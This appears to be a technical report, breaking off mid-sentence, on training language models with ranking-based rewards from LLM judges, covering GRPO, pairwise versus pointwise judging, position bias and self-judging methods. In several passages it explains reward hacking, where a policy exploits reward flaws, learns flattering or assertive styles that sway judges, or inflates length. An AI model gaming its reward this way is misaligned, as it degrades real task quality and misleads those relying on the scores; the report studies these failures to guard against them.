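# Ranking-based rewards for training language models without reference solutions

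## Reinforcement learning when answers cannot be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. Some procedure scores each answer the model gives to a prompt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the procedure can check the answer against the correct result. A short story, a travel plan or a research report has no correct result to check against, so ranking-based rewards derive the scores from comparisons. A judge, usually another language model, compares several answers to the same prompt, and answers that win get higher scores than answers that lose.

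In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. An *output* is one complete response sampled from that distribution. When the model acts as an agent, the output includes its intermediate steps and tool calls. The *reward* is the number assigned to an output.

### One training step

Many ranking methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. A GRPO step starts from a prompt, for which the current policy samples a *group* of N outputs. Each output receives a reward. The algorithm then converts each reward r into an *advantage* A, which measures how far the output lies above or below the rest of its group:

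A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's N rewards. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If a model produces four outputs to one maths problem and only the first and last are correct, their rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with N − 1 instead of N, which shrinks the four advantages to about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on.) If only the first output had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had been correct, every difference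 from the mean would be zero, and so would the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that group's rewards.

The way GRPO calculates advantages already makes it a comparative method. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 yield the same advantages as 10, 0, 0, 10 or 101, 100, 100, 101. A mediocre output gets a positive advantage in a bad group and a negative one in a good group. The rewards therefore only need to capture the order and relative spacing of outputs within a group, which comparisons can provide.

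The update itself needs some restraint, because a large change based on a handful of samples can wreck a model. Write ρ for the ratio between the probability that the updated policy gives to an output and the probability that the policy gave to it when sampling. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. Once an output with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as probable as before, a further rise gains nothing; for a negative advantage the same holds below 1 − ε. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalises distance from a reference policy, and β sets how heavily. In practice *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula to each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at a time, and in the basic version all tokens of an output share one advantage.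 The clipping comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO puts the group mean in the critic's place and saves the cost of training it.

DeepSeek trained the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) only on questions whose answers a program could check. It ran 10,400 training steps, sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

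### Where the reward comes from

GRPO works with any source of rewards, and three are in common use.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a check against a known answer, a test suite or a rule. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It gave an output 10 points if a verification function found it correct and 0 otherwise. For school maths problems, the function extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the answer key. For instructions such as a required format, it tests whether the output complies. DeepSeek used the same idea for code, compiling each program and running it against prepared test cases. Such checks take little compute and are hard to sway with persuasive wording, but they do make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect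 Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish false negatives, where the check rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one, and derive corrections for both.

A *scalar reward model* is a language model that returns one number for one output, after training on pairs in which somebody has marked the better output. The first GRPO runs, in *DeepSeekMath*, took their rewards from a trained model of this general kind, although the subject was mathematics. The standard way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the scores fix the probability that one output beats another:

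P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each output an even chance. A lead of 1 point gives the leader a 73% chance, a lead of 3 points 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same principle. To train the reward model, one takes each pair from the data, calls the preferred output w and the other l, and minimises the average of

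loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred output 1 point above the other output, and 1.31 when the preferred output is 1 point below. Training to reduce this loss raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's.

This loss depends only on the difference r_w − r_l, and both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for just one prompt would not change the loss. So the reward model learns which of two poems is better, but not whether a poem with a score of 2 is better than a travel plan with a score of 1. GRPO suits such a model well, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant specific to the prompt. But GRPO keeps the relative size of the gaps between scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) object to this in *GOPO* because a reward model learns from comparisons which output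 is better, and they consider the size of its score differences much less trustworthy than the order.

The third source is a *judge*, a language model prompted to score outputs. This requires no preference data, only a capable model and a description of what counts as good. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), that description is a list of weighted criteria for each question, which a language model writes using a reference answer as guidance. The criteria are classed as essential (a response that misses one is invalid), important, optional, or pitfalls. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers software-writing agents, describes a variant that subtracts weighted penalties for failed criteria and warning signs from the result of an ordinary check. A rubric gives each output an absolute score with one call to the judge, but the same paper notes that the score is only as good as the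 rubric's completeness and calibration.

DeepSeek trained its final model with rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic, and with a scalar reward model for general requests. It trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek used the reward model only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second training stage, because longer training on it could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed, without doing the task better.

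### Three meanings of "no reference solution"

The phrase covers situations that call for different things from a judge.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places tasks on a spectrum. Mathematics and coding are at one end, questions with loosely structured answers are in the middle, and creative writing and long conversations are at the other end, where quality depends on what people prefer. A poem, for example, has no correct version, so no fact could prove a judge wrong. We can check only whether the judge agrees with readers, who disagree among themselves.

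An open research problem may have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. Two attempts at it differ in correctness as well as appeal, so a judge can be wrong, for instance by preferring a fluent but unsound argument to a clumsy but sound one. Nobody can catch the mistake during training. A proof-checking program can replace the judge when the attempt is a fully formal proof, but informal arguments, forecasts and much scientific work cannot be checked this way.

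Optimisation problems are different again, because the quality of an attempt can be measured exactly while the best attainable value remains unknown. In the travelling salesman problem, a program must find a short tour through a set of cities. A simple evaluator can check that the tour visits every city once and add up its length, but finding the shortest tour may be infeasible for large instances. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, trained models on 12 programming-contest tasks of this type. They ran all the programs in a group on the same hidden test instances and ranked them on each instance. They preferred ranks to the numerical scores because scores may span thousands of points on one instance and only tens on another, so the first would dominate an average of raw scores. Since these comparisons don't depend on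 opinion, any weakness in the resulting training must come from how the ranks are used.

Most of the methods that follow concern tasks judged by taste, such as writing a poem, but many researchers also apply them to open problems without noting the difference. When a policy's outputs win more comparisons, it has succeeded at writing poems if the judge's taste is representative, but its answers to open problems may only have become more persuasive.

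### How comparisons entered the field

Learning from comparisons predates conversational language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and players of Atari video games behaviour for which nobody could write down a reward, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical score, and each comparison took them three to five seconds. Judging everything the agent did would still have taken people far too long, so the researchers fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the agent on it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the backflip took about an hour of their time.

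Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a scalar reward model on them, and optimised a policy against it with PPO. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from length. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The reward included a KL penalty, partly to keep the policy from producing summaries unlike those the reward model had seen in training.

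Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure to all kinds of requests. To collect comparisons faster, they had labelers rank 4 to 9 outputs per prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The trained labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from somewhat inconsistent judgments. The loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so the researchers shifted the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

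In all of this work, people compared outputs to train a reward model, and the policy trained on that model's scores. Using human comparisons directly as the reward would have taken too much labour. If people compared every pair of outputs within each group in a run the size of DeepSeek's, the 16 outputs for each question would form 120 pairs. With 32 questions per step, that would require 3,840 comparisons per step and about 40 million over the whole run. The entire dataset of Stiennon and colleagues would cover 17 steps.

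Language models that can judge removed the obstacle, because they can compare the policy's own outputs with one another while it trains. Researchers were trying this by early 2024, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 base their rewards on such comparisons. Jia and colleagues pick one output from the group at random and have a judge compare the others with it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge, and an output's reward on each criterion is the share of the group's other outputs that it beats. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count each output's wins within the group. They based this choice on an experiment with two reward models trained on the same preference data, a scalar model and a *generative reward model*, which writes out its judgment of two outputs as text. The generative model was considerably more accurate at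 picking the better of two outputs, but most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers turned its judgments into probabilities and used those as scores in training.

Another advantage of comparing outputs during training is that the judge evaluates the same outputs the update will reinforce, whereas a reward model must extrapolate from the outputs of earlier policies. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, because a frozen judge also has fixed weaknesses, which the policy may learn to exploit during training.

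### From comparison to update

With comparisons as the source of reward, a training step runs as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of N outputs to one prompt.
2. A rule selects which outputs to compare: every pair, or a smaller number, often with one output as a fixed point of comparison (an *anchor*).
3. The judge compares them and names the better output of each pair, sometimes after several votes or with the order of presentation reversed.
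4. A formula converts the wins and losses into one reward per output, for example the share of comparisons won.
5. GRPO or a variant of it turns the rewards into advantages.
6. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, and the next step begins with fresh samples from the changed policy.

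## Comparing outputs instead of scoring them one at a time

A judge can assess a group of outputs by *pointwise scoring*, in which it reads each output alone and gives it a number, or by *pairwise comparison*, in which it reads two outputs together and picks the better one. For a group of 16 outputs, pointwise scoring takes 16 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 120. Pairwise comparison therefore has to produce a clearly better reward to justify the extra calls.

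### Compressed scores

As a policy improves, its outputs to the same prompt become more alike, and a pointwise judge starts to give them nearly the same score. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes groups whose scores all lie between about 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The random variation in the judge's scores does not shrink as much. When the judge repeatedly scored every output for one example prompt, the scores of a single output varied about as much as the scores of different outputs.

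GRPO then amplifies this variation, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge scores the same four outputs twice (the numbers are invented):

| Output | First score | Advantage | Second score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | +1.34 | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.86 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.82 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.82 | −1.34 | 0.88 | +1.34 |

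No score changed by more than 0.06, yet D went from worst to best. Training on the first set of scores would have made D less likely, while training on the second would have made it more likely, with an equally strong update.

The same variation changes the advantages little when the outputs clearly differ in quality. If the first scores had been 0.80, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20, the advantages would again have been +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34. Moving each score by the same amount as in the table would change them only to +1.41, −0.44, +0.33 and −1.31. GRPO gives both groups advantages of about the same size, although the scores of the group in the table carry almost no information about which output is better.

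Some judges give every output the same score, which leaves nothing to rank. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that many models did this when scoring replies. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), on grading language learners' speech, also found that pointwise scores were coarse and often tied. It cites an extreme case from Shibata and Miyamura's 2025 work on essay grading with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human graders and 1 is perfect agreement, pointwise scoring reached 0.021 and pairwise comparison reached 0.633.

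Comparing outputs helps because the judge doesn't have to apply the same standard across calls and can detect small differences that a coarse scale would round away. It can't help when the outputs are equally good. A ranking always puts one output first, so GRPO would turn a random ranking into advantages as large as those from a ranking based on real differences.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested judges on such close pairs. For each of 29 tasks, he took two good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and had two OpenAI models score and compare them. The average score difference was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both picked winners when he asked for a comparison. The judges may have been responding to real differences too fine for a ten-point scale, or to differences that don't matter. His data cannot distinguish these possibilities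 because nobody had established which response was better.

### How much more accurate is comparison?

Programming problems allow a cleaner test, because hidden test cases decide which program is correct. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pairs of programs. Each pair addressed one olympiad-style problem, and an online judging system had accepted one program and rejected the other. A language model then judged the programs both by scoring each one alone and by comparing the two in each pair.

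When the model judged programs one at a time, it correctly classified 96.4% of the accepted programs but only 62.2% of the rejected ones. It classified both programs correctly in 59.2% of pairs. When it saw the two programs together, it picked the accepted one in 86.2% of pairs.

The 27-point gap overstates the advantage of pairwise comparison because the pointwise figure counts ties as failures. A pointwise judge that calls both programs correct is wrong about one of them, but it has tied the pair, not put it in the wrong order. The published percentages imply that this happened in 37.2% of pairs. In another 3.0% the judge called both programs wrong, and in only 0.6% did it get both the wrong way round. If ties were broken at random, pointwise judging would order 79.3% of the pairs correctly. That is about 7 points below pairwise comparison, or somewhat more if some of the pairwise misses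 were also ties.

The kind of error also matters for training, because a tie between two outputs gives no training signal, while a reversed verdict rewards the worse output. Pairwise comparison ordered more pairs correctly than pointwise scoring did, but it may also have reversed up to 13.8% of the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often each protocol picks a correct program from a larger pool. For each of 64 hard problems, they had 20 candidate programs, of which 11% were correct on average. Choosing the program with the most favourable pointwise verdicts, after 14 verdicts on each program (280 per problem), gave a correct program for 26% of the problems. Choosing by 40 pairwise comparisons per problem gave one for 23%. Comparison therefore did nearly as well with a seventh of the calls, though each call included two programs. The experiment doesn't show that comparison is more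 accurate when pointwise judging gets a larger budget.

These results concern judging rather than training, on tasks where answers are objectively right or wrong. *OpenDeepThink* doesn't train a model. It uses comparisons to select programs, has a model rewrite the better ones, and repeats. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, accuracy rose by 5 points in mathematics and 17 in physics but fell by 25 in the humanities and social sciences. Only six of the questions were in physics and eight in the humanities and social sciences, so these changes could be due to chance. If they are real, comparison is least reliable in the humanities and social sciences, where ranking-based rewards could be most useful.

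In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether comparing outputs works better than scoring them individually. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge, and varied only how they converted the judge's feedback into rewards. The model scored 32.13 on a benchmark of research tasks before training. After one pass through the data, it scored 38.60 when the reward was a single overall score per report, 42.79 when it was based on scores for separate criteria, and 46.25 when it was the share of pairwise comparisons the report won.

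By the end of the second pass, the model trained on a single score had fallen back to 32.14, while the one trained on comparisons had reached 50.57. Compressed scores could explain some of this gap, but at least part of the weakness of pointwise scoring came from how the scores were combined. GDPO, a pointwise method that normalises the scores on each criterion separately before combining them, had reached 50.71.

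Differences of a few points in this experiment deserve caution because the same 72-billion-parameter model supplied the training rewards and graded the final reports. The results also changed sharply between similar settings. In one version of the researchers' own method, repeating the comparisons four times instead of three lowered the first-pass score from 52.28 to 46.33.

### When comparison misleads

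Comparing two outputs side by side exposes all their differences, including those that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how strongly such differences affect the verdict. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, using questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for conversational models. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and told it to leave the factual content alone. The rewriting reversed 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the preferences derived from scoring each answer separately.

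A second experiment used prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The researchers compared answers that all followed the instructions but differed in style, so the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise scoring gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, whereas pairwise comparison produced a tie in only 2% to 7%. The pairwise prompt allowed ties and included instructions to consider only the formatting and disregard length.

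These results have the same cause as compressed scores. A judge that gives two outputs the same score is hard to sway with irrelevant features, but it may also miss a real improvement. Yet when Tripathi and colleagues compared a plain answer that followed every instruction with an assertive one that broke one or two, pointwise scoring kept identifying the better answer while pairwise accuracy fell sharply.

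The 35% figure is less certain than the result on formatting because the quality of MT-Bench answers can't be checked, and some rewritten answers may really have been better. The researchers also did not test judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, leaving that for later work.

Reasoning alone may not solve the problem. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the protocols on two sets of pairs for which people had marked the better output. The first was MT-Bench, with ordinary model answers. The second was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse output looks polished but fails to follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

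| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Comparing two outputs was more accurate than scoring each one separately on ordinary pairs, but less accurate on adversarial pairs. The gap on adversarial pairs was 16 points for the oldest of the three judges but only 2 for GPT-4o, so stronger judges may be better at resisting superficial appeal. Asking GPT-4o to reason before judging lowered its pairwise accuracy on these pairs from 85.9% to 83.1%. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict, and 64 of them accurately described the weakness of the output that the judge went on to choose.

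Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyse each output separately, then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, the level of pointwise scoring, but lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%. For GPT-4o, both results changed by less than half a percentage point. PrePair adds only modest computation in a training group, because the judge analyses each output once and can reuse that analysis in every comparison.

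Comparisons can also help train a pointwise judge, which scores one item at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) turns each training item into a pair, trains the judge on both the single items and the pairs, and then uses it only to score single items. This improved the judge's average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 2.5 points.

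Comparison works better when the outputs differ too little in overall quality to show on the judge's scale, while pointwise scoring works better when the task has a definite criterion and the outputs also differ in some attractive but irrelevant way. Where neither condition dominates, the choice may matter little. The study of counterspeech (replies to online hate speech) found no significant difference between the protocols overall. On one measure, the coherence of a reply, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's scores agreed better with the reference labels (0.353, where 0 is chance) than its comparisons did (0.245).

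Comparison can become less reliable during training. The outputs in a group come from the same policy, so at first they probably resemble the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench. But if comparisons favour an assertive tone, each update makes that tone more common, and the policy may learn to produce outputs on which comparison fails.

### Inside one comparison

The designer of a comparison first decides what to show the judge. In the diagnostic on programs, the judge saw the problem and two programs. For agents, the final answer may not be enough, because two travel plans can look equally good even if one agent looked up the train times and the other invented them. Zhang and colleagues therefore show their judge each answer with the reasoning and tool calls behind it, along with a rubric that covers all three. This gives the judge more evidence, but it makes the prompts longer and rewards reasoning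 that merely looks sound. It also complicates the comparison with pointwise methods, because Zhang and colleagues' pointwise baselines judged only the answers.

The judge's prompt must also say what "better" means. Zhou and colleagues' prompt asks which program is more likely to pass the tests. If both seem wrong, the judge must pick the one that would need fewer changes. This rule matters for training because every output in the group may be wrong on a hard problem, and a verifiable reward would then give all of them zero. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a separate rubric for each training prompt before training began and kept it fixed. Judges may still disregard their instructions, as some did when told to consider only formatting.

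*Split and Merge* (2023) describes three forms the verdict can take: a score for each output, a rating of how strongly the judge prefers one of them, or a direct choice between them. Scoring each output is still a comparison because the judge assigns the scores with both outputs in view.

#### Order

Judges often favour the output in a particular position, regardless of its content. The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders. If the judge scores both outputs each time, one can add each output's scores from the two orders, as Zhang and colleagues do. Suppose outputs A and B deserve scores a and b, and the judge adds a bonus c to whichever comes first. A gets a + c when it comes first and a when it comes second, for a total of 2a + c. B's total is likewise 2b + c, so the difference between the totals is 2(a − b), which doesn't depend on the bonus.

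This works only if the bonus is the same in both orders. When the verdict is a direct choice, one can instead count a win only if the same output wins both times, and treat disagreement as a tie. Both methods double the number of calls. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by presenting each pair once, in a random order. Random ordering stops the bias from favouring any particular output across many comparisons, but the bias still adds noise to each one.

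The size of the bias varies between judges. Yagubyan reports that the first response won most votes in 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and in 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, which was not significantly different from half. These figures are somewhat uncertain because he says both that the order was random and that the first-named response always came first.

#### Ties and repeated votes

If a judge may declare a tie, a common rule gives each output half a win. Judges disagree about when to declare one. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes a system for emotional support, compared the verdicts of three language models. Each pair agreed on 66% to 76% of cases when a tie counted as a separate verdict, and on 82% to 91% of the cases in which neither model declared a tie. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the outputs differed at all.

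Pairwise judges rarely declare ties, even between equally good outputs, so repeated votes identify close calls better than the judge's own tie option does. A two-to-two split amounts to a tie, even if each vote named a winner.

Yagubyan asked each of two small, older judges for 50 verdicts on each of 29 deliberately close pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, but the rate varied widely between pairs. Half the pairs had a rate of no more than 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while more than a quarter had rates above 20%. To match the result of all 50 verdicts with 95% probability, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average, and 15 on the least stable pairs. Clearer pairs should need fewer.

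Taking eleven votes on every pair in a group of 16 would require 1,320 calls for one prompt. Training may not need that many, because the reward combines an output's verdicts against several opponents, which averages out some of the noise, especially in larger groups. If each verdict flipped independently with a probability of 13.6%, the flips would give an output's share of wins a standard deviation of about 0.20 in a group of 4, where it meets 3 opponents, and about 0.09 in a group of 16, where it meets 15.

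Collecting more votes from a judge removes only random variation, not a consistent bias such as a preference for longer outputs. In Yagubyan's data, the two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 76% of the tasks, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority in 25% of the cases he tested. Repeating one judge's votes with the same prompt would not have revealed either problem.

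#### More than two outputs at once

In *listwise comparison*, the judge reads three or more outputs together and ranks them, scores them, or picks the best. A single call can then cover a group of 8, which would otherwise need 28 pairwise comparisons. Yang and colleagues tried an intermediate method in which the judge picks two winners out of four. Their best result was 55.09 with groups of four and 55.04 with pairs.

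With longer lists, the ranking of two outputs may depend on what else is on the list. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, A, B and C, and then replaced C with D. The order of A and B should have stayed the same, but the larger model reversed it in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last and in 13.5% when it came first. For the smaller model, the rates were 10.5% and 17.0%. In training, an output's reward could therefore depend on which other outputs the policy sampled, even if the judge's assessment of each had not changed.

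### Who judges

The simplest choice of judge is a model stronger than the policy, such as the 72-billion-parameter judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment. It can recognise qualities that the policy cannot yet produce. But running a large judge thousands of times per training step takes a lot of compute, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger one to use.

A generative reward model can be smaller because it learns to judge from preference data. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one that reads several responses together and writes a score for each. They compared it with a scalar reward model by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. They then measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Training with the scalar model lowered the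 score from 41.61 to 36.40, while training with the generative model raised it slightly, to 42.24. Seeing the responses together may explain the difference, but the two reward models also differed in how they produced their scores.

Either kind of separate judge normally stays fixed while the policy improves. The third option is to use the policy to judge its own outputs. This saves the memory a second model would need, and the policy's judging can improve along with its writing. The risk is that the policy will fail to detect its own mistakes.

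#### SERL: rewarding consistent judgments

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train one model to both write and judge outputs, without any human preferences. For each prompt, the model writes four outputs, which form six pairs. It then judges each pair twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgments. The reward for an output is its share of wins.

Two rules keep the model from winning by writing longer outputs. A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. Its weight is the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a winning output 10% longer than its opponent earns 0.91 of a win.

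The judgments receive rewards too. If output A has a higher overall share of wins than output B, a judgment that prefers A to B gets +1, and one that prefers B gets −1. If the shares are equal, the judgment gets 0. GRPO then trains the same model on both sets of rewards.

Ou and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, which was already trained to follow instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the advantage of long answers, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 62.16%. In separate runs on summaries and stories, the trained model had win rates of 62.83% and 61.50% against the original, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

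The researchers then removed parts of the method. Without the reward for consistent judgments, the AlpacaEval result was 54.50%. Without the swapped order, it was 54.01%, and the model began to prefer whichever output came second. Without the length rules in the summarisation run, the average output soon exceeded 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 in the full method. These failures show that self-judging is risky because training changes how the model judges as well as how it writes, so a small bias can grow.

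The consistency reward cannot correct such a bias if all the judgments share it. Suppose the model always preferred the more flattering of two outputs. The most flattering output would win all its comparisons, the next would lose only to that one, and so on. Every judgment would agree with the overall ranking and receive +1. The reward moves individual judgments towards the model's majority view, which helps only when that view is right. Because language models did all the evaluation, the results also do not show whether people would prefer the trained model's writing.

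#### URPO: learning to judge from human rankings

Lu and colleagues' method, URPO, gives the judge outside evidence by training one model on three kinds of data. On maths and coding problems, the model receives a verifiable reward. On preference data, it reads several responses whose correct ranking is known and writes a score for each. On open-ended instructions, it writes eight responses and scores them all in a single prompt, and GRPO uses those scores as the rewards.

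For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking earns 1, and a completely reversed ranking earns −1. Three responses form three pairs, so a ranking that gets two pairs right and one wrong earns (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the preference data and the checkable problems. After this practice at judging, it starts to reward its own open-ended writing.

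When both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for training with the separate generative reward model. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, URPO scored 16.46, compared with 12.08. URPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval with two other starting models, but with one of them, Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored slightly lower on AIME (21.25 against 22.50).

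Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the better response. But that model was trained without open-ended instructions and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The 44.84 on AlpacaEval came from a different training run, for which they give no RewardBench result.

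When they left out the preference data, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, only about 5 points above the untrained model. They conclude that a model without prior instruction training cannot become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone. SERL improved its policy without using preference data during training, but it started from a model that had already learned something about people's preferences from earlier training.

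## Turning wins and losses into one reward per output

GRPO needs one number for each output, but a judge that compares pairs produces a table of results. Suppose the policy has written four stories, A to D, and the judge has voted ten times on each pair. Each row shows the votes that one story won against the others (invented numbers):

| Story | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
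|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 7 | 13 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 |

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues say that any conversion into rewards should give the better of two outputs the higher reward, and that the difference between their rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality. Any sensible conversion of this table ranks the stories A, B, C, D, so sensible conversions differ mostly in the size of the gaps between rewards.

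### Counting majority wins

The simplest conversion is to decide each pair by majority and count each output's wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A gets 3, B gets 2, C gets 1 and D gets 0. Voting theorists call this the Copeland score, after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it for elections in 1951.

Wang and colleagues use this count, multiplied by a constant, and argue that it meets both of their requirements. It meets the second only loosely, because A beat B more clearly than B beat C, yet both gaps are exactly 1. Whenever the majority verdicts form a ranking without ties, the rewards are N − 1, N − 2 and so on down to 0, regardless of how far apart the outputs are.

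Majority counting also treats a narrow result as a full win. A judge with no preference would give one side or the other at least six of ten votes about three times in four, so B's 6–4 win over C may be due to chance. If two of B's votes had gone to C, B and C would have swapped rewards. But if A is plainly better than B and the three votes for B were random errors, a full win for A is right.

### Averaging the votes

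The *win rate* keeps the size of each victory. Write w_ij for the votes that output i won against output j, and n for the number of votes on each pair. Then

win rate of i = (sum of w_ij / n over all other outputs j) / (N − 1)

A gets (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80, B gets 0.57, C gets 0.43 and D gets 0.20. If two votes between B and C had gone the other way, each would have scored 0.50. These averages are a version of the Borda score. In the election method of the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

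With a single vote on each pair, the win rate is the Copeland score divided by N − 1, and GRPO turns both into the same advantages. With several votes, the two scores can put different outputs first. Suppose A had beaten each of the others 6–4, while B had beaten both C and D 9–1. A would still win all three majorities, but B would have a win rate of 0.73 against A's 0.60. A deserves the higher reward if the judge's votes vary only because it makes random mistakes. If they vary because the stories appeal to different tastes, the case for B is stronger, because it wins more votes overall.

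The names of rewards in the literature don't always match their formulas. Ou and colleagues call the reward in SERL "Copeland-style", but its formula adds up individual votes, so apart from its length rules, the reward is a win rate.

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each output, so the two results of a comparison always add up to one.

A wide margin in votes shows that the judge is consistent, but the difference in quality may still be small. For example, a careful judge might vote 10–0 for a story over a copy that differs only in a misspelt title, which would give the correct version a 100% win rate in that comparison.

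### What a win rate estimates

The opponents in a group are random samples from the current policy. An output's win rate therefore estimates a definite quantity:

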